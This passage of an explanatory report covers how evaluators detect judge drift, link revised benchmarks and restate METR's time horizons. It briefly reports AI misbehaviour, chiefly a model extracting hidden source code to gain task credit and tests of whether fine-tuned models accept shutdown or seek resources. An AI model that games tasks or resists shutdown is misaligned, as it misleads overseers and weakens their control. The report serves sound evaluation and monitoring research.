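A constant judge also measures rare behaviour poorly, and severe harms are usually rare. Suppose that s is 90%, f is 5%, and a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests. The judge flags 5.9% of answers, and most of those are false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls only to 5.4%, which looks like a minor improvement.

Keeping the judge constant can be difficult. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study when the provider restricted it as an old model, and the Perspective API does not let researchers call its previous versions. A judge with published weights avoids this problem, but its mistakes also remain unchanged. For an evaluator who switches judges, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the new judge mark a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. This works because only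 a change in the judge can alter those scores.

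## How can an evaluator tell whether the system or the yardstick has moved?

An evaluator can separate a change in the system from a change in the judge by remeasuring something that cannot have changed, most easily a set of saved answers. If today's judge scores last year's answers lower than last year's judge did, the judge has become stricter, because the text is the same. Without this check, a new score from a new judge has several possible explanations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

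### Splitting a six-point fall

Suppose a chatbot's safety score, the share of its answers that a judge marks as safe, falls from 92% to 86% between two yearly tests. Both the chatbot and the judge are new versions. An evaluator who saved last year's answers, and can still run last year's judge, can fill in four scores:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's answers | 92% | 88% |
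| New system's answers | 89% | 86% |

Switching the judge first lowers the score from 92 to 88, and then switching the system lowers it to 86, so the judge accounts for four points of the six-point fall and the system for two. Switching the system first lowers the score from 92 to 89, and then switching the judge lowers it to 86, so each accounts for three points. Averaging the two results gives 3.5 points for the judge and 2.5 for the system.

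The routes disagree because the new judge is less sensitive. In the earlier formula M = a + b × θ, the gap between two systems' scores is b times the true difference between them. That gap is three points with the old judge and two with the new, so the new judge's b is two-thirds of the old one's, as long as each judge treats both systems' answers alike.

If the old judge is no longer available, the evaluator can still fill in three of the four scores, which is enough for one of the routes. However, the estimate of the judge's effect may be more certain than the estimate of the system's effect. Suppose each system gives 1,000 answers, and the new judge changes 50 of the old verdicts from safe to unsafe and 10 from unsafe to safe. The resulting four-point drop has a standard error of about 0.8 points, because both judges marked the same answers. The two-point difference between the systems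 comes from two different sets of answers. If these are independent samples, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The evaluator would know that the judge had become stricter, but not whether the chatbot had become less safe.

To make any of these comparisons, an evaluator who kept only the scores would have to run the old system again, after checking that the endpoint still serves the same model. Pozzobon and colleagues made the comparison in the table's top row by rescoring HELM's saved answers.

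### Anchors for a judge that may change silently

The four-way comparison works when the evaluator knows that the judge may have changed, but a company that monitors its product continuously may not know this. Li considers a company in which a cheap AI judge scores every answer, a stronger AI judge scores a sample, and a monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. An alarm could mean that the product is worse or that the strong judge is stricter than before.

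Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside some anchors, which are answers that people have already scored. Li's main experiments use 200. After every fifth answer from the product, the current strong judge rescores one anchor, picked at random. The monitor then calculates a gap:

g = (y − h + 1) ÷ 2

Here y is the judge's score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the gap g is 0.5. If the judge's score is 0.75 and the human score is 0.5, g is 0.625. The baseline, g₀, is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors.

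The judge does not have to agree with people, as long as its average disagreement with them stays the same. Because the human scores, h, are fixed, the average gap moves by exactly half the change in the judge's average score, whatever the human scores are. The human scores mainly reduce noise in the test, because subtracting them removes much of the difference between good and bad anchors.

### Evidence as winnings

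One high or low gap means little, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. Li does this with a method based on betting, in which a gambler's winnings measure the evidence. To test whether a coin is biased towards heads, for example, she starts with $1 and bets a fifth of her money on heads at every toss, at even odds. Heads multiplies her money by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the multiplier averages 1, so she makes no profit on average. If it lands heads 60% of the time, her money typically grows by about 2% per toss and passes $100 after about 230 tosses.

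Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value. It can't be negative, and its average must be at most 1 if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that the gambler's chance of ever turning $1 into $100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100. No rule for when to stop can raise her average result in a fair game above the $1 she started with. If she stopped as soon as she had $100 and got there in 2% of games, those wins alone would bring the average to $2.

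The guarantee covers the whole game, so an evaluator can look at the evidence after every new score and stop or continue for any reason. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews the methods with this property.

Li's monitor places two kinds of bet for each quality that the judge scores:

the judge has become harsher: e = 1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

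the judge has become more lenient: e = 1 + λ × (g − g₀)

The stake λ depends only on earlier gaps and is capped so that e can't go below zero. If the judge has not changed, g averages g₀ and e averages 1. If the judge now scores the anchors 0.1 lower on average, g falls by 0.05. With a stake of 1, the first bet then multiplies the winnings by 1.05 on average.

In Li's first dataset, HelpSteer2, the judge scores five qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, so there are ten bets. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%, each bet is allowed a 1% risk. The anchors therefore raise an alarm when any bet has grown to 100 times its starting stake.

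The verdict is "none" if neither the main monitor nor the anchors raise an alarm. It is "judge" if the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of answers after it, which Li calls the guard window. It is "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors raise none by the end of the window.

The anchors include no new answers from the product, so a worse product cannot set them off. If only the system has changed, the risk of a wrong "judge" verdict is therefore at most 10%. But "judge" is also the intended verdict when both the system and the judge have changed, so the product may still be worse even though the company should not trust the main alarm yet. Rescoring saved answers could then show how much each change contributed.

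### How often the verdict was right

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, using scores that real judges had given and introducing a change after the first 300 answers. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised average scores by at most 0.072. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, with a median delay of 498 answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on a second dataset of summaries. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, it caught the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

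None of these runs ended with the system wrongly identified as the cause, partly because the judge had become more lenient. The main monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. The greater risk with such a judge is that it hides a real decline.

A harsher judge is a better test of attribution. Li gave the original judge a prompt that told it to keep top marks for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On HelpSteer2, this lowered average scores on four of the five qualities, by 0.04 to 0.15. The judge changed in all 120 runs, and in half of them the product also became worse. The table shows how often the verdict was "system", which missed the change in the judge:

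| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 answers | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 answers | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. It was correct in all 120 on the summaries, where the strict prompt had lowered scores more and the anchors had picked up the change sooner. (Li's text gives this last result as 240 of 240, but the table of results contains 120 runs.)

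These errors occur because the main monitor and the anchors use the same judge. When the judge becomes stricter, both accumulate evidence of a change, and if the main monitor raises its alarm too far ahead of the anchors, the change is wrongly attributed to the system. Li showed this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25 and using a window of 50 answers. On HelpSteer2, the full set of anchors took a median of 120 answers to react, and no runs attributed the change to the system. The smaller, slower set took 420, about 300 more than the main monitor, and 98 of 120 runs attributed the change to the system. A company that makes its main monitor more sensitive therefore also needs more anchors or more frequent rescoring. A longer window also helps, but it delays the diagnosis when the product really has become worse.

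A verdict of "none" does not rule out a decline in the product. In the same setup, with the full set of anchors, the product declined while the judge stayed the same in 60 runs, and 17 of those runs ended in "none".

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Li compared the betting method with a rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry's default. The z-test compares the average gap of the most recent anchors with the baseline, and raises an alarm if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. A single test therefore has a 5% risk of a false alarm, but the monitor repeats the test after every new anchor score, which adds to the risk. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

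Consecutive windows share most of their data, so rolling tests are not independent, and the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests. But the risk still becomes large over a stream of 1,200 answers, which contains 240 anchor scores. On streams in which nothing changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for HelpSteer2, about as often as 27 independent tests would, and 67% of the time for the summaries. The betting method's false alarm rate was 3% on both.

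Raising a test's threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it can also make the test miss real changes. Li used 60 unchanged streams to set a higher threshold for the Page–Hinkley test, a standard method for detecting change. On HelpSteer2, the test then gave false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs. The betting method was much better at detecting this small change, but it took a median of 498 answers, compared with 130 for the rolling test in the runs where that test detected the switch.

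Some of that delay comes from requiring the limit on false alarms to hold indefinitely. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that an evaluator who commits to a fixed end date can use a lower threshold, but may lose control of the false alarm rate if they monitor past that date.

### What "no change" could hide

An evaluator who finds no change should also say how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan built an instrument for this, modelled on how a laboratory checks a scale. The laboratory weighs the same object twice, then weighs objects of known weight, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

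Kaplan's test has three sets of prompts. Thirty test whether a model would turn down resources or powers it doesn't need, and thirty test whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. The other 35 are harmful requests. A second AI model classifies the answers.

Kaplan had every model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the questions about resources, which he calls self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The classifier contributed between 2% and 16% of it, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

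Kaplan made models with known amounts of harmful training by training copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any extra training can change a model. With reasoning switched off, the copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained only on correct advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original model's. An evaluator who compared a harmfully trained copy with the original would have blamed the harmful advice for this drop as well.

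The smallest change the instrument can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the measured one to be significant 80% of the time. On self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, but 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason. On the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so that test could miss a sizeable loss of safety. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

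When Kaplan found no change, he calculated how large a change would still be consistent with the data. The copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the copy trained on correct advice, and his calculation ruled out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. This limit is somewhat too tight because he tested the two copies on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

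### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

The limit of 3 points applied only to the model as Kaplan had tested it, with its reasoning on. When he switched the reasoning off, the same copy scored 30 points lower. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
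|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until almost all of the advice was harmful, but measurements of its internal activity moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. At 75% harmful advice, the power-seeking measurement had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. These measurements are hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice also moved the power-seeking measurement, by about twice as much as the harmful content added.

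A little reasoning removed most of the effect. In a separate experiment on the 75% copy, the drop was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with reasoning limited to 256 tokens, which often cut the model off before it had finished. Meaningless filler of the same length may have reduced the drop by less. The model did not seem to be planning something harmful and then covering it up, since less than 2% of replies paired harmful reasoning with an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that the medical training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again.

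Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. If an operator did so with the 75% copy, its safety score would collapse that day, and an evaluator would probably blame the new setting, even though it had only exposed a change that training made earlier. Testing with reasoning both on and off would reveal that change in advance. However, Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models, and he doesn't know whether reasoning hides as much in larger ones.

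### Leaked anchors

Anchors and saved answers stop working if the new judge has learned them. A judge trained on the anchors and their human scores could keep scoring them as before while scoring everything else differently. Li's anchors came from a public dataset released for training models that score answers, so a later judge may well have seen them.

Zhang and Yang asked two versions of Qwen, used as judges, to identify the research proposals they were scoring, and checked the titles they gave. The newer version recognised 29% of the proposals and the older one 12%, which showed that the judges differed in what they had seen before. Their scores differed more on recognised proposals, but these were also older and better, so familiarity may not be the reason.

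Keeping anchors private is safer, but a company that uses a hosted judge must send them to the judge's provider each time it rescores them. The company can still keep the human scores private. Leaked test questions are a separate problem because a new system that has trained on them will look safer in the four-way comparison than it is in use.

### Anchors that don't match new requests

A judge may also treat new requests differently from the anchors. Zhang and Yang measured how much stricter newer judges were, first on 48 anchors and then on a larger pool of proposals. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on the pool. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. An evaluator who used the anchors to estimate how much of a fall was due to the judge would have overestimated it for Gemma and underestimated it for the GPT models.

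Averages can hide a change, as with the new Gemma, which was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. In Li's method, winnings grow steadily only if the average gap moves, so a change like this could go unnoticed for a long time. Li also pools anchors from every topic, which would dilute a change limited to, say, answers about code. Averaging results from the questions put to the system can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change in the average over seven kinds of behaviour, although the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points.

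*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), which proposes a framework without testing it, recommends checking every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It also suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes, for instance from an answer to a refusal. If 5% of requests switch one way and 5% the other, the refusal rate stays the same but this share is 10%. Since models often give different answers to the same question, an evaluator would need a null test like Kaplan's to know how much switching is normal.

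Another option is to keep the old system running and give it today's requests. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send each prompt to both an approved model and the current one, score both answers with the same tool, and use a betting-based statistical test to check whether the scores differ. They removed the safety training from three open models in stages. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered version almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The scoring tool, the Perspective API, has changed without notice before, but such a change would not cause false alarms here because it would affect both models' answers equally if the models were the same. The approach requires the approved model to stay unchanged, and it doubles the number of answers to generate and score.

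### Blind spots that old and new judges share

None of these comparisons can reveal a harm that both the old and the new judge overlook. Suppose the new system starts giving subtly dangerous medical advice in 10% of its answers, and both judges mark that advice as safe. All four scores in the two-by-two table would be the same as if the advice were sound. Li's anchors would not help either, even if people had correctly labelled some such answers as harmful. The baseline already includes the original judge's disagreement with those people, and the test detects only changes from that baseline.

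Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots. His null test only partly supports this, because it compares two sets of answers from the same model and so can't show that a judge makes the same errors on answers in a different style. Chouldechova and colleagues found that error rates can shift when the style differs. Blind spots are also a practical concern, since the classifier Kaplan used for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

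Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, one small judge was right 46.3% of the time when it voted once and 48.2% when it voted five times. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that a scorer that reads only surface features can reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They propose testing judges with pairs of answers that differ by one small edit. The verdict should change when the edit alters the quality the judge is supposed to measure, but not when it alters only the wording. An evaluator could apply this to safety by changing one dose or instruction in a harmless answer to make it dangerous, then checking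 whether each judge's verdict changes. This can expose a blind spot that the judges share, but only for harms the evaluator has thought to include.

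## How should a benchmark be recalibrated when its tasks, judge or software change?

Evaluators often have to change a benchmark on purpose. Its questions may have become too easy for current models, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the company that runs the judge may retire it. Old and new scores are then comparable only if the evaluator can estimate what a score on the new version would have been on the old one. Educational testers face the same problem whenever they revise an exam, and in 1986 a few seemingly minor revisions spoiled a national reading test in the United States.

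### The reading test of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests a national sample of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. Education Week (1988) put the sample at about 100,000 students then. The 1986 results suggested that in two years reading had got much worse among 9- and 17-year-olds but slightly better among 13-year-olds. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, held back the results for more than five months while it looked for a mistake.

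Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the many changes to the test. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, had listed some of these in advance, including a new definition of who was old enough to take part and a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported a 15-member review panel's finding that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The panel thought that such changes might have hurt weaker readers most, since the gap between high and low scores had widened. It also suspected that the 1984 results were unusually high. Tougher graduation rules may have driven more students to drop out, which would have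 raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained.

These were plausible explanations, but Beaton and colleagues concluded that nobody could estimate the effect of the changes from existing data. In 1988 NAEP therefore gave students both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to compare them directly. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its earlier level by 1988, according to Rothman (1990) in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Most of the reported fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP again left those results out of its report on long-term trends.

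The report ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The 1986 test had followed that advice in one sense, because it reused questions from 1984, but everything around those questions had changed. An evaluator who keeps a benchmark's questions but changes the system prompt or tools has likewise changed the measure.

Zwick and colleagues expected NAEP to change over time, and recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. By then, testers would know how hard it was relative to the older questions, and whether that had changed.

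### Carrying a score back to the old version

Linking means placing scores from two versions of a test on one scale. The two versions must share either some questions or some test-takers. Sharing test-takers is easier with AI models than with students, because students get tired and learn from the first test, while a model snapshot can take both versions without remembering the first.

The simplest method, mean linking, adds the difference between the two averages:

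old-scale score = new score + (m_old − m_new)

Here m_old and m_new are the average scores on each version of the models that took both. A second method also allows for a difference in spread, using the standard deviations s_old and s_new:

old-scale score = m_old + (s_old ÷ s_new) × (new score − m_new)

Mean linking corrects for a change in the offset a in the earlier score formula, M = a + b × θ. The second method also corrects for a change in the sensitivity b, because a more sensitive version spreads the same models' scores further apart.

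Suppose that a safety benchmark reports the percentage of a model's answers that are safe. The evaluator writes a harder version and runs five older models on both versions. A new model, F, takes only the new one. The last column shows each new score after linking with the second formula:

| Model | Old version | New version | New score on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 52% | 62.8% |
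| B | 72% | 60% | 69.3% |
| C | 74% | 69% | 76.6% |
| D | 81% | 73% | 79.9% |
| E | 86% | 81% | 86.4% |
| F | not tested | 77% | 83.1% |

The five older models average 75% on the old version and 67% on the new one, with standard deviations of 9.2 and 11.3. F's linked score is therefore 75 + (9.2 ÷ 11.3) × (77 − 67), or 83.1%. Mean linking would give 85%, which is too high because it doesn't adjust for the wider spread of scores on the new version. Linking reduces the apparent fall from E's 86% to about three points, from the nine points given by a direct comparison with F's 77%.

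The link is uncertain, though. For the five older models, the linked scores miss the actual old scores by up to 2.7 points. The typical miss is the square root of the sum of the squared misses divided by three (five models minus the two quantities that the link estimates), which is 2.3 points. An approximate standard error for F comes from the usual formula for predicting from a fitted line:

2.3 × √(1 + 1/5 + (77 − 67)² ÷ 510) = 2.7 points

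The 510 is the sum of the five models' squared distances from their average on the new version. With only five models, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors in each direction, so F's score on the old scale could be anywhere from 74% to 92%. Twenty linking models with the same scatter would narrow the interval to about five points in each direction.

That interval is too wide to show whether F is less safe than E. But on the new version, E scored 81% and F scored 77%. If the new version has 1,000 questions, the four-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it is fairly good evidence of a decline. An evaluator deciding whether to approve F should rely on this direct comparison and use the link only to extend the long-term series.

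### The Rasch model

Linking percentages can also give impossible results. In the example, a perfect score on the new version would become 101.8% on the old scale. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, avoids this by working with probabilities for individual questions:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

P is the probability that a model at safety level θ answers a question of difficulty d safely. (The usual symbol for difficulty is b, which here already stands for sensitivity.) The formula can be rearranged as

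ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ − d

For any one model, the difference in log odds between two questions therefore depends only on their difficulties.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every θ and every d leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an evaluator fits the Rasch model to each version separately, the two scales can therefore differ by a constant, which the evaluator can estimate from the questions the versions share. For example, if three shared questions have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 on the old scale and −0.9, −0.2 and 0.5 on the new one, each is 0.4 lower, so adding 0.4 to every θ and d on the new scale aligns the two. If a fourth shared question had become 1.5 easier, the evaluator would need to find out why, since its answer might have leaked.

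We can also estimate the constant from the five older models if we treat all the questions in a version as equally difficult. The models' log odds average 1.15 on the old version and 0.75 on the new one, a difference of 0.40. Adding that to F's log odds of 1.21 gives 1.61, which is 83.4%. The two methods give similar results here, but their results would differ more for models close to 0% or 100%.

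### Linking 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar formula to put whole benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the capability of the model and D the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope α, which the Rasch model lacks, allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. To fix the scale, the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting has 2.65.

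The method works poorly where scores bunch together at the top or bottom. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. A safety test on which nearly every model scores 98% could hardly distinguish a good model from an excellent one.

A single number also can't describe every model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If an evaluator linked those two benchmarks using only Claude models, the link would be wrong for Gemini. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that had run the models with different scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps), so the models shared between benchmarks were not quite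 the same systems on each one.

Safety seems even harder to reduce to one number than capability, which Ho and colleagues measured. Training that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. A revised benchmark that changes the balance between harmful and harmless requests could therefore reverse the ranking of two models, and no formula that preserves their order could then convert scores from the old version to the new one.

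### How METR restated its time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has revised one widely used measure several times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR gives priority to measurements that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Its formula for the chance of success is

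P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the Rasch model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. But METR takes the difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' results, so in principle new tasks should fit on the same scale without linking.

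In practice, the estimates moved. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 of the old tasks unchanged. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

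| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new estimates gave older models shorter time horizons and newer models longer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had added them without strict selection rules. It also reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This provides limited reassurance because those intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new sets overlapped substantially.

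METR moved to different testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both sets of tasks with both programs. The results for o3 fill in the same kind of two-by-two table that can separate a new judge from a new system:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
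| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Averaging these two effects as ratios gives a fall of about 8% from the software. The same average for the change of tasks, under the old and new software, gives a rise of about 37%. These figures are rough because every estimate in the table has a wide confidence interval, but they are consistent with METR's conclusion that the tasks mattered much more than the software.

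The next revision, on 3 March 2026, changed neither but corrected a mistake in METR's analysis that had made the fitted curves too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the available tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had exaggerated its time horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR (2026) then examined how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on those METR had kept private. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected the gap came from a few optimisation tasks at which the model was especially good.

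As a check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. An evaluator who revises a series of past scores should therefore check that better results can't produce a worse score.

Later reanalyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned the scale because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult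 for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the conversion from human time to difficulty is wrong in some range, adding tasks in that range can change a model's horizon even when the model is the same.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the existing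 scale, but open-ended tasks that people judge may measure something else. Combining them with automatically scored tasks would hide the contrast between the two.

### What to keep and what to publish

METR could make its corrections because it had kept the necessary data. The March correction needed no new tests, since METR could refit the curves to saved results. The January revision did, and METR retested only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR had tested two models on the new tasks, using the old software, before their provider retired them. An evaluator should therefore run both versions as soon as the new one is ready, before a model or judge becomes unavailable. An evaluator can apply a new judge to old models' saved answers, but new questions require running the models again.

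A version number should cover everything that can alter the score: the questions, the answer key, the judge and its instructions, the scaffold, the code that turns results into a number, and the treatment of cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same tasks could publish very different horizons if one counted such runs as failures and the other excluded them.

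The restated series should be published alongside the old one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both sets of estimates public, with the data, the code and a dated list of changes. Readers can see that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 because METR changed its measurement. By contrast, Google replaced the live estimates on its flu website in 2009.

Removing faulty questions is the easiest change to handle if the evaluator has kept the result for each question. Suppose a model gave 170 safe answers out of 200, or 85%, and the evaluator later finds that ten questions had a faulty scoring rule. If two of the 170 safe answers were to those ten questions, the restated score is 168 out of 190, or 88.4%. The evaluator can recalculate every old model's score this way without rerunning any models. This works less well if the faults are so common that the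 remaining questions no longer cover the subject, or if nobody can recreate the old test conditions. It may then be better to withdraw the comparison, as NAEP did with its 1986 results, and start a new series.

It also helps to decide in advance what will trigger a revision. METR wrote in January 2026 that there were relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. It did not warn on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A rule could have required new tasks once any model's measurement passed, say, half the length of the longest well-tested tasks. For a safety benchmark, another useful trigger would be a change in a frozen reference model's score that is larger than the usual difference between repeat tests. A worse score for a new model should not trigger a revision, because the benchmark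 exists to detect that result.

### When recalibration hides a real decline

Adjusting a measure until it looks stable may remove the change it was meant to detect. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist on NAEP's review panel, thought the panel was making this mistake. She argued that the 1986 decline was real and that schools had caused it, partly by teaching less phonics to young children. Edward Haertel, who chaired the panel, replied that changes in curriculum "just don't happen that fast." The 1988 retest mostly supported Haertel, but it found a slight decline, including among the 13-year-olds whose scores had at first appeared to improve. Haertel also saw the danger in the panel's position. According to Rothman, he said that an assessment was not much use if people looked for other explanations for every surprise.

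His argument about speed would be much weaker for AI. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight with one update, so a sudden fall in a safety score is no reason to assume the test is at fault.

Running the same models on the old and new versions of a benchmark is a safer way to link the scores than assuming that two different groups of models are equally safe. Suppose last year's leading models averaged 80% on the old version of a safety benchmark and this year's average 74% on the new one. An evaluator who assumes that both groups are equally safe will add six points to every new score. If this year's models are less safe, that correction hides the decline. If the evaluator instead runs last year's models on the new version, any difference between their two scores must come from the test, apart from noise. Without an independent measure to fit to, such as the CDC's flu figures,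 a safety evaluator who keeps recalibrating could end up fitting the scores to what they expect.

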